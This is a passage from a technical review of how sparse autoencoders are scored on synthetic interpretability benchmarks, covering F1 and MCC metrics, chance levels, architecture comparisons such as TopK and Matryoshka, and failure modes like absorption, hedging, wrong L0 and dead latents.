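The reported F1 is an average over latents, each scored against its best match rather than its one-to-one match. In our example, latents 1 and 2 would both be scored as detectors of feature 1. Both could score well, and the average would not show that feature 2 is missing, so it makes sense to read F1 together with uniqueness.

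F1 does not measure how strongly a latent activates. A latent that outputs 0.01 whenever its feature fires with strength 5, and 0 otherwise, gets a perfect score. An output of 0.01 when the feature is off counts as a false detection.

### L0 and dead latents

L0 is easy to compare with the truth because the experimenter knows how many features were active. But equal counts don't show that the right latents fired, and the right count isn't obvious either. SynthSAEBench-16k has an L0 of 34, and its 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of that. If an autoencoder had one latent for each of those features and an L0 of 34, more than a quarter of its firings would be wrong even if it detected every occurrence of those features.

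A latent that fires exactly as often as its feature has equal precision and recall. If the latent fires more often than the feature, precision falls below recall. Increasing L0 should therefore lower precision and raise recall, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this when they varied L0 from 15 to 45.

MCC is much less sensitive to L0 than F1 is. Chanin compared the two scores across five architectures. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily for four of them and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for the fifth, the Matryoshka autoencoder. MCC rose gently or levelled off, and stayed above 0.55 throughout. Which architecture performs best at a given L0 can therefore depend on the score used.

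Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many samples it is tested on. Choi and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one sample in a million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count latents that never fire over a million samples, and found that some latents that looked dead during training still fired occasionally. Even a perfect latent can look dead if its feature is very rare. The rarest features in the uneven version of Korznikov and colleagues' data fire about three times in a million samples, so a perfect latent for one of them would have roughly a 73% chance of never firing in a test of 100,000 samples.

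### Two quantities called MCC

Some papers from 2026 use MCC to mean something other than the average cosine defined above. Choi and colleagues match latents to features by cosine, as above, then compute the ordinary correlation between each latent's output and its matched feature's true strength across many samples. They call the average of these correlations MCC and use "decoder cosine similarity" for the average cosine.

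*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also uses MCC to score the recovered strengths, and tracks the decoder's cosines separately. This version of MCC arguably suits the name "correlation coefficient" better. It comes from earlier work on separating mixed signals, where a score of 1 means that the strengths are correct apart from their order and scale.

The cosine and correlation versions of MCC can differ widely for the same autoencoder. One of Choi and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders, trained on data with 3,072 planted features, had an average cosine of 0.98 but an average correlation of 0.83, so it recovered the features' directions almost perfectly and their strengths less accurately. A TopK autoencoder trained on data with 12,288 planted features scored 0.18 on cosine and 0.02 on correlation. MCC values from two papers are comparable only if both papers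 used the same version.

### What would random directions score?

The 0.18 in the last example may look like a small success, but random directions would do nearly as well. A score that picks the best of N random cosines in d dimensions will be well above zero, at roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

which is the approximation used earlier for the overlap between planted features. For 12,288 features in 768 dimensions it gives 0.16.

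For Korznikov and colleagues' data, with N = 3,200 and d = 100, the formula gives 0.40, a slight overestimate because there are so few dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's exact formula for random directions gives an average of about 0.36. An average cosine of 0.36 would therefore be no better than chance on this dataset, but more than twice the chance level of about 0.15 on SynthSAEBench-16k. The share of features with a cosine above 0.8 doesn't have this problem, because a random latent will almost never get that close.

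Uniqueness has the most misleading chance level. If 4,096 random latents are each matched to their nearest feature out of 16,384, few will share a feature, and uniqueness will be about 0.88. With equal numbers of latents and features, it would be about 0.63. A high uniqueness score is informative only if the latents also match their features well.

Chance-level F1 is close to zero. A latent that fired at random, at the same rate as its feature, would have precision, recall and F1 equal to that firing rate, which is below 1% for most of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench-16k.

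### How high can the scores go?

A score of 1 is possible on both MCC and F1, because a hypothetical autoencoder that uses the planted directions and the true strengths achieves it. It is harder to say how high a trained autoencoder could score.

An autoencoder's F1 is usually compared with that of a supervised probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sampled 2 million activation vectors from SynthSAEBench-16k and trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, with the true firings as labels. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The features are therefore detectable from the activations, so missing information in the data can't explain a much lower score from an autoencoder.

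The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because they had labels and tuned thresholds. For each feature, the researchers tried 499 thresholds and kept the one with the best F1 on data held out from training, whereas a latent's threshold is fixed at zero.

The probes' score isn't a hard limit either. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 with a method that runs an autoencoder as usual, then switches off any active latent that contributes little to the reconstruction. This removes about a third of the active latents. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation vector and can't account for other features that might explain it, so it isn't surprising that a method that accounts for them can score higher.

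Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that features can be stored linearly without being readable linearly. They roughly estimate that, with a million features and 100 active at once, about 920 dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery, while linear recovery needs about 20,000.

The best available estimate of the MCC ceiling comes from the same comment thread. The post's author trained only a decoder, with 4,096 directions, and gave it the true firings in place of an encoder's output. This removed all encoder error, yet MCC was only about 0.87. The author doubted that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents could do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss. This was one informal experiment at one width, so 0.87 is not a proven bound. By this estimate, a score of 0.84 on this benchmark is much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

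### Why F1 and MCC can disagree

The best autoencoder in the post actually scored that 0.84, with an F1 of 0.97. A commenter asked how latents could fire at the right times and still point in noticeably wrong directions.

The likely explanation is that features without a latent of their own leak into the directions of those that have one. Suppose a parent feature always fires at strength 5, and a child with a perpendicular direction fires half the time the parent does, also at strength 5. The autoencoder has a latent for the parent and none for the child. Whenever the latent fires, the activation vector contains 5·d₁ from the parent and, on average, 2.5·d₂ from the child. The decoder direction that gives the lowest squared error is proportional to this average, and its cosine with the parent is

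5 / √(5² + 2.5²) = 0.89

The latent can still fire exactly when the parent does, so its F1 can be 1.

SynthSAEBench-16k has many such children. If an autoencoder learns the 4,096 most common features, 6,784 of the 8,192 great-grandchildren have no latent. The parent's decoder direction can then tilt towards the children, which is a form of hedging. The post's author had expected this to lower F1 as well, but apparently it doesn't have to, because the encoder has its own weights and can still detect the parent accurately.

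A latent can also point in the right direction but fire far too often, as happens when L0 rises. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, MCC went up for every architecture and F1 went down. They suggest that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference by other features.

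## How much of the planted structure do sparse autoencoders recover?

In 2026, two teams measured recovery for the standard architectures, with conflicting results. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK did far better than the other architectures and that Matryoshka did badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did best, but they didn't train a TopK autoencoder. In both studies, some autoencoders reconstructed the data fairly well without learning the right features.

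### A dictionary of exactly the right size

The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues rules out some common excuses for failure. The autoencoder has a latent for every planted feature, the researchers set its L0 to the true average of 20, and there are no correlations to mislead it. This table gives the share of planted features that had a cosine above 0.8 with some latent:

| Architecture | Equal firing rates | Long-tailed firing rates |
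|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 9% (297 features) |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% (225 features) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

With equal firing rates, TopK recovered nearly all of the planted structure, while the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK and JumpReLU still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

TopK's result shows that the data contain enough information to find nearly all the directions. BatchTopK's failure is surprising because the two methods are so similar. The true number of active features varies, mostly between 15 and 25, so BatchTopK's flexible budget ought to suit the data slightly better. The gap probably comes from how training proceeds rather than from what either architecture can represent. Korznikov and colleagues guess that TopK's simpler mechanism is more stable on this kind of data.

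They also call TopK's success an artifact of the simplified setting, because it did not carry over to a real model, where TopK autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights scored about as well as fully trained ones. But when they later ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, which has correlations and hierarchies, TopK came first again, so its advantage isn't limited to the simplest data.

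With long-tailed firing rates, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached an explained variance of 0.71, and all four architectures recovered mainly the most common features. Matryoshka found slightly more moderately common features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most common ones.

The percentages in the right-hand column give equal weight to a feature that fires on three in a million samples and one that fires on 6%. Another measure is the share of all feature firings that the recovered features account for. If BatchTopK's 297 features are the 297 most common, each fires on at least 2.5% of samples, and together they account for about 60% of all firings. Under the same assumption, the 43% of features that TopK recovered account for nearly 99% of firings, and the features it missed each fire on fewer than one in a thousand samples. Whether missing those features counts as a failure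 depends on what the autoencoder is for. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behavior in a model might care most about the rarest features.

In the long-tailed data, features responsible for 60% of the firings contribute roughly 60% of the variance, so most of BatchTopK's reconstruction score of 0.71 could come from features it did find. That explanation doesn't work for the result with equal firing rates, so that result is stronger evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct data from the wrong features.

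In the abstract of their February 2026 preprint, Korznikov and colleagues gave 9% as the recovery figure for sparse autoencoders in general, but 9% is BatchTopK's result. In a later version, they state more carefully that three of the four architectures recover only 7–9%.

### Five architectures on SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead used fewer latents than features, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. L0 can't be set directly in L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, so a program adjusted the weight λ of the sparsity penalty during training until each one reached its target L0. Matching L0 matters because an autoencoder with more active latents usually reconstructs better, whatever its architecture.

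Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published exact scores for two of the L0 values:

| Architecture | F1 (L0 = 25) | F1 (L0 = 20) | MCC (L0 = 25) | MCC (L0 = 20) | Uniqueness (L0 = 25) | Explained variance (L0 = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
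| L1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The standard deviation across seeds is below 0.01 for every score, so most of these differences are not due to luck in training.

Matryoshka has the best F1 at both settings and the best MCC at an L0 of 25. Its latents point to about 4,091 different features, out of a possible 4,096. Its F1 is still well below the 0.974 that the supervised probes reached, and its MCC is somewhat below 0.87, which may be the practical ceiling at this width.

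Matching Pursuit shows the reverse pattern, with the best reconstruction and the worst F1. Many of its directions are roughly right, since its MCC of 0.69 is far above the chance level of 0.15, but its latents fire at the wrong times. Its uniqueness of 0.83 is lower than the 0.88 that random directions would get, so many of its latents are near copies of one another, or at least match the same features.

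BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well, but JumpReLU scores slightly lower on F1 and MCC at higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this surprising because the two methods are so closely related, and they could not explain it.

The choice of L0 matters more than the choice between those two. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raises the F1 of both from 0.73 to 0.82, even though the 4,096 most common features have a true L0 of about 25. At 20, the latents miss more features, but the drop in false detections outweighs this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the lower optimum to absorption. If the "golden retriever" latent has taken over part of "dog", one latent fires where two features are active, and an autoencoder forced to use 25 latents fills the remaining places with false detections. Matryoshka, which has less absorption, does better at 25 than at 20.

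### How much depends on training details?

Some of the differences between architectures may reflect how much work went into training each one. JumpReLU was especially sensitive to its training settings. With Anthropic's recommended settings, about 200 of its 4,096 latents died. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso greatly reduced this number by raising the initial threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and starting with longer decoder directions. They also replaced the usual auxiliary loss with the one from TopK autoencoders, which slightly improved scores at every L0.

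Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated a separate auxiliary loss for each group of latents in the Matryoshka autoencoder. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the full autoencoder has missed. But a dead latent among the first 128 needs to reconstruct what those 128 have missed, which is much more because they must reconstruct the activations alone. Without this change, Matryoshka scored worse, especially at low L0. Even with it, some latents almost stopped firing at an L0 of 15, which seems to be why Matryoshka loses its lead on MCC when L0 is low.

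The group sizes may also have helped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the Matryoshka losses to the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The benchmark has 128 root features, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, so the first group has exactly one latent for each root. The roots are also the most common features. A researcher working on a language model could not choose group sizes to match the feature counts in this way.

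### Changing the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested the ranking on altered versions of the data. One had a much deeper hierarchy, again with 128 roots but two children per feature and six levels below the root. That puts 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees, compared with 10,880 in the standard version. The general pattern stayed the same, so Matryoshka's success doesn't require four children per feature, although the number of roots still matched the number of latents in its first group.

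Raising the scale of the random correlations from 0 to 0.25 (the standard value is 0.1) increased explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. This is consistent with hedging, which makes reconstruction easier and detection worse.

Changing the spread of firing strengths also left the broad ranking alone: Matryoshka was still best at finding features and Matching Pursuit at reconstruction.

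All these variants keep the trees, so they can't show how much of Matryoshka's lead depends on hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues used data without hierarchy, and Matryoshka had no lead on it.

### Why do the two studies rank architectures differently?

The most obvious explanation is that the data has no hierarchy. Matryoshka's extra losses push general features into the early latents, but when features are independent and fire at equal rates, none is more general than another. Korznikov and colleagues put half of the latents in the first group, so 1,600 latents had to reconstruct samples built from 3,200 equally common features. Mixing features is a natural way to do that. This could explain why Matryoshka's advantage disappeared, but not why BatchTopK and JumpReLU also failed.

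Overlap between features is probably the main reason scores were so much lower in this experiment. Suppose we knew the correct directions and projected an activation vector onto each of them. In the 100-dimensional data, the 20 active features would add interference with a typical size of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 to an inactive feature's projection, while the strength of an active feature is about 1. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would therefore look at least as strong as a typical active one. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the interference is only about √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 times the typical strength, so an inactive feature would almost never look that strong.

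A more realistic setting can remove difficulties as well as add them. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it would only be more difficult, since three architectures fail even when features are independent, but that doesn't follow. SynthSAEBench-16k has correlations and hierarchies that their data lack, but it also has much less interference, and BatchTopK reached an MCC of 0.76 on it.

However, differences in the data can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last there too. They scored recovery by the average cosine between true features and their nearest latents, allowing k latents per sample:

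| Architecture | Average best cosine (k = 20) | Average best cosine (k = 100) | Explained variance (k = 20) | Explained variance (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The scoring rule alone can make recovery look much worse. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents might have an MCC of 0.75, as BatchTopK did in the other study at an L0 of 20. If we average over all 16,384 features instead, its score drops to about 0.3, because the 12,288 features without a latent have scores near the chance level of 0.15.

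Korznikov and colleagues don't state how many latents they used in this test. If they averaged over planted features, as in their own experiment, TopK must have had more than 4,096 latents. With only 4,096, there would be four features for each latent, and a latent placed evenly between four perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, well below TopK's 0.64 and 0.83. So the two studies probably used different numbers of latents on the same benchmark, which makes their scores hard to compare.

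The scoring rule explains the order of the architectures less convincingly. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK and Matryoshka are nearly tied in both studies, with BatchTopK slightly ahead on the cosine scores. The large disagreement appears at other settings, with Matryoshka ahead on MCC at an L0 of 25 but behind on average cosine at an L0 of 100, about three times the true L0 of the full benchmark. Matryoshka's reputation as the best architecture also rests partly on F1, which Korznikov and colleagues did not report. The rest of the disagreement could come from width, group sizes or the special auxiliary loss. Training TopK and Matryoshka at several widths with the same recipe could settle this with fairly little compute, since one run on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100.

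Until then, the claim that Matryoshka recovers features best seems safe only for narrow autoencoders on hierarchical data, and only among the five architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. TopK may well recover features even better than Matryoshka.

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Both studies show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. BatchTopK's result with equal firing rates is the clearest example. On SynthSAEBench-16k, Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance of any architecture tested but the lowest F1.

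The same problem arises when tuning a single architecture. When BatchTopK's L0 goes from 20 to 25, its explained variance rises from 0.789 to 0.792, while its F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.73. A researcher who measured only reconstruction would conclude that the autoencoder had improved slightly.

The explained variance of 0.67 in the synthetic experiment was a sign that something had gone wrong, because an autoencoder that had learned the true features could in principle have come much closer to 1, given the right number of latents and the right L0. This comparison doesn't help much with language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with an explained variance of about 0.85, and nobody knows how high that number would be if the autoencoders had found the model's true features.

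Reconstruction is still some guide to how architectures compare on recovery. In the last table, explained variance ranks the architectures in the same order as recovery when k is 20, and in almost the same order when k is 100. But the absolute level of explained variance is misleading, since BatchTopK explains 80% of the variance at k = 20 with an average best cosine of 0.32. The two rankings also stop matching once the comparison includes Matching Pursuit, which selects its latents in a different way, or the Matryoshka autoencoders of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose extra losses worsen reconstruction somewhat by design.

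## Why does good reconstruction reward the wrong features?

An autoencoder's loss depends only on how close its reconstructions are and how few latents it uses. If a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, training will move towards the wrong dictionary, and more data won't help. Examples with two or three features are enough to show this.

The first two examples use the same two features, "dog" and "golden retriever". "Dog" fires on 30% of samples, and "golden retriever" fires on 10%, always together with "dog". Both fire at strength 1, and their directions, d₁ and d₂, are perpendicular. So 20% of the activation vectors are d₁, 10% are d₁ + d₂, and the rest are zero.

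### Absorption

An autoencoder with one correct latent for each feature has an L0 of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Suppose instead that the second latent's direction blends d₁ and d₂, and that the "dog" latent stays off whenever a golden retriever is present. Every sample with a dog now activates exactly one latent, so L0 falls to 0.3, while the reconstruction is still perfect. Any sparsity pressure favors this code, even though its "dog" latent misses a third of all dogs.

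Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the problem its name and showed that an autoencoder can slide into it gradually. They describe a family of autoencoders with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

encoder directions: d₁ − δd₂ and d₂

decoder directions: d₁ and d₂ + δd₁

When both features fire, the first latent outputs 1 − δ and the second outputs 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)d₁ + d₂ + δd₁, which is d₁ + d₂ for every δ. When only "dog" fires, the first latent outputs 1 and the second 0, which is also correct. The L1 penalty, however, depends on the average sum of the outputs:

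0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 − δ)

This falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3 as δ rises, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows the second decoder direction to grow longer than one. If we fix its length at one, the second latent has to output up to √2 to compensate, and the sum ends at 0.34, so absorption still lowers the loss.

In the matching experiment, an L1 autoencoder with four latents learned four perpendicular features perfectly when they fired independently. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the most common one did, without changing how often it fired. The two latents for that pair learned the absorbed code, and the other two stayed correct.

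The merger is perfect only when the features fire at fixed strengths. When the parent's strength varied, the child's latent could no longer supply the right amount of the parent's direction every time, and the parent's latent made up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent output only 0.22, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. This partial absorption also appeared in a milder form when the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy. F1 doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires, so it misses much of this effect.

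Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They used first letters as the concept because nobody disputes which words start with S. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B looks like a detector for such words, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fires instead. This latent's direction has about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

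They also tested whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence of absorption, and stronger than a disagreement between a latent and a probe. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test only counts cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. But first letters are a narrow kind of concept, and the rates could be quite different for others.

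The absorbed code is efficient for compression, since "golden retriever" already implies "dog". But a person who uses the "dog" latent to find dogs will miss some without warning, and the same would be true of a latent used to monitor a model for deception.

### Hedging

Now give the autoencoder a single latent for the same two features. Ideally it would learn "dog" and ignore "golden retriever". Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction w of length one (a "tied" autoencoder) and there are no offsets. The reconstruction is then (w · a)w, and the squared error is ‖a‖² − (w · a)². Minimizing the error means maximizing the average of (w · a)², which equals wᵀMw, where

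M = [[0.3, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The diagonal entries of M are the features' firing rates, and the off-diagonal entries are the rate at which the features fire together. The best w is the top eigenvector of M, about (0.92, 0.38), which matches neither feature. Its average error is 0.059, compared with 0.1 for the pure "dog" direction, so the loss rewards the autoencoder for tilting its latent more than 20 degrees away from the correct answer. Limiting L0 doesn't discourage the tilt, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same samples as the untilted one.

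Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent autoencoders, this time with offsets, on two perpendicular features. The first fired on 25% of samples, and they varied how the second depended on it:

| Relationship | Second feature's rate when the first is on / off | What the latent learned | Did a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | The first feature only | Not needed |
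| Hierarchy | 20% / 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% / 10% | The first, plus some of the second | Yes |
| Negative correlation | 10% / 20% | The first, minus some of the second | No |

A short calculation explains the signs. If the latent fires exactly when the first feature does, and the offset is free to adjust, the decoder direction with the lowest error is

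d₁ + (q₁ − q₀)d₂

where q₁ and q₀ are the two rates in the table's second column. This predicts a second component of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four cases. The offset takes care of whatever doesn't depend on the first feature. In the independent case, it did learn the second feature's direction with a size of 0.2.

With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases. In the hierarchical case, adding the second latent replaced hedging with absorption. Width is therefore hard to choose, because a wider autoencoder hedges less but absorbs more.

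The nested losses in Matryoshka autoencoders prevent absorption, but the first group of latents is in effect a very narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues noticed that, in the encoder, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts some. They tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner losses less weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each smaller group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several SAEBench scores over both standard Matryoshka and ordinary autoencoders. The fix is only partial, because they also show that one weight can't always balance the errors for every family of features.

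To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents, and continued training with and without the additions. If the old latents contained pieces of features that the autoencoder had no room for, training with the new latents should remove those pieces from the old ones. The researchers measured how much the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions. The difference was positive at every width they tried on Gemma-2-2B, up to 65,536 latents, though it was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets.

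This evidence is less direct than the evidence for absorption. It shows that old latents contained parts of the new latents' directions, but nobody knows whether the new latents are true features.

### The wrong L0

An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on their five-feature model, in which two features are active on average, and with an L0 of 2 it learned all five perfectly. When they started another autoencoder at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that dictionary. Each latent whose feature was positively correlated with the first feature added some of the first feature's direction to its own. When the correlations were negative, the latents subtracted some of that direction instead, and with no correlation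 they didn't mix.

If two perpendicular features of strength 1 are both active but only one latent may fire, a correct latent leaves out one feature, giving a squared error of 1. Tilting the first latent from d₁ to d₁ + 0.1·d₂, rescaled to length one, reduces the error on these samples to 0.80. On samples with only the first feature, it raises the error from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless samples with only the first feature are more than 20 times as common as samples with both. Even then, a smaller tilt would lower the average error, because the reduction is proportional to the tilt and the increase is proportional to its square.

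Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this, which implies that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. But the proof is for autoencoders without offsets, and it predicts positive mixing whenever two features sometimes fire together. It doesn't explain why uncorrelated features stayed separate in the experiments, or why negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. The offset is probably responsible, as it was for hedging.

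The larger model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would choose an autoencoder in which every latent is wrong over the correct dictionary.

Setting L0 too high seems less harmful. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, whereas one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

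Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 without ground-truth data by measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine of 0.09. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, it was lowest at about 7.6, which is the true L0 of the 25 most common features.

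On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

An L0 of 200 is probably not right for everything a model represents, though. In one Gemma layer the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. *A is for Absorption* found that first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Those were different autoencoders and a different test, but the best L0 may well vary between concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect something similar at an L0 of 750, where some latents seemed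 to fire too often and others not often enough.

### Rare features

Leaving out a feature that fires with probability p and strength s adds about p·s² to the average squared error. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the most common feature fires on 40% of samples with a mean strength of 5, so leaving it out adds about 10 to the error. The rarest fires on 0.05% with a mean strength of 4, so leaving it out adds 0.008, roughly a thousand times less. The loss does not account for how important a feature is to the person studying the model.

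If a sparse autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, it reduces reconstruction error most by using its latents for common features. Even a small difference in frequency can determine which feature is learned. In the hedging experiment, when the features fired independently, the only latent learned the feature that fired 25% of the time rather than the one that fired 20%.

If there are enough latents for every feature, a rare feature is still worth learning. The benefit of its latent and the L1 penalty for using it are both proportional to the feature's frequency p, so rarity alone doesn't make the penalty outweigh the benefit. But the average training signal is also proportional to p, so a rare feature has much less influence on what a latent learns. Spare latents can also learn frequent combinations of features. An autoencoder might learn "red triangle" in addition to "red"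 and "triangle", since firing one latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than firing two.

Changes to training can recover some of the rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested autoencoders with 16,384 latents on data with the same number of planted features. Resampling (restarting inactive latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly) and auxiliary losses substantially improved the standard architectures, and the improvement extended to the rarest features.

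It is hard to check whether autoencoders neglect rare features in language models, because the models' true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues note that even extremely wide autoencoders appear to miss some. Autoencoders can still learn some rare features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples and was among the most interpretable, with an F1 of 0.97. It also reports no correlation between how often a latent fired and how interpretable it was. That comparison includes only features the autoencoder learned, so it can't measure how many rare ones it missed.

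### Dead latents

A latent that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to update it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that many latents are dead before training begins, and traces this to the average activation vector, μ.

Before training, the offsets are zero, and a latent with encoder direction e receives the input

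e · a = e · μ + e · (a − μ)

The first term is the same for every sample, and only the second depends on what the sample contains. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets a constant boost of about 10 and fires on every sample, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

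The size of the problem depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If we check 100,000 samples, the share of latents whose input is never positive is about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. This is practically zero at γ = 1, 30% at γ = 8 and 46% at γ = 40. TopK autoencoders do worse, because a latent with a positive input must also beat its competitors. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, a similar formula predicts that 97% are dead at γ = 8.

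Some of these latents revive during training. In the synthetic experiments, latents that had only lost the TopK competition revived fairly quickly, as their competitors' outputs shrank. Those with permanently negative inputs revived only after the decoder's offset learned μ, which took far longer when μ was large. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. The usual auxiliary loss helped at moderate γ but much less at high γ, because it doesn't make the decoder learn the offset faster.

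Setting the offset to the average activation from the start fixes this. On synthetic data with γ = 40, it raised the average best cosine between learned and planted features from 0.38 to 0.97. Random directions would score about 0.38 on data of this size, so the uncorrected autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the planted features.

Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents with permanently negative inputs and 0.89 for TopK. The worst death rates were mostly on models of proteins, genomes and images. With the same settings, 72% of latents died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and almost none died on the language model GPT-2. The researchers could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried.

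So outliers of this kind are probably not a major cause of dead latents in language models. The many dead latents that Gao and colleagues saw there may have had other causes, since high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents. Centering isn't always enough for other models. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions out of 4,096 contain 99% of the variance, and most latents stayed dead until the researchers rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

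### When is full recovery possible?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for conditions under which an autoencoder recovers the true strengths of all features. They assume that features fire independently and equally often, that no two planted directions have a positive cosine, and that the autoencoder has tied weights and no offsets or sparsity penalty. Their main theorem is that the planted directions minimize the reconstruction error if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

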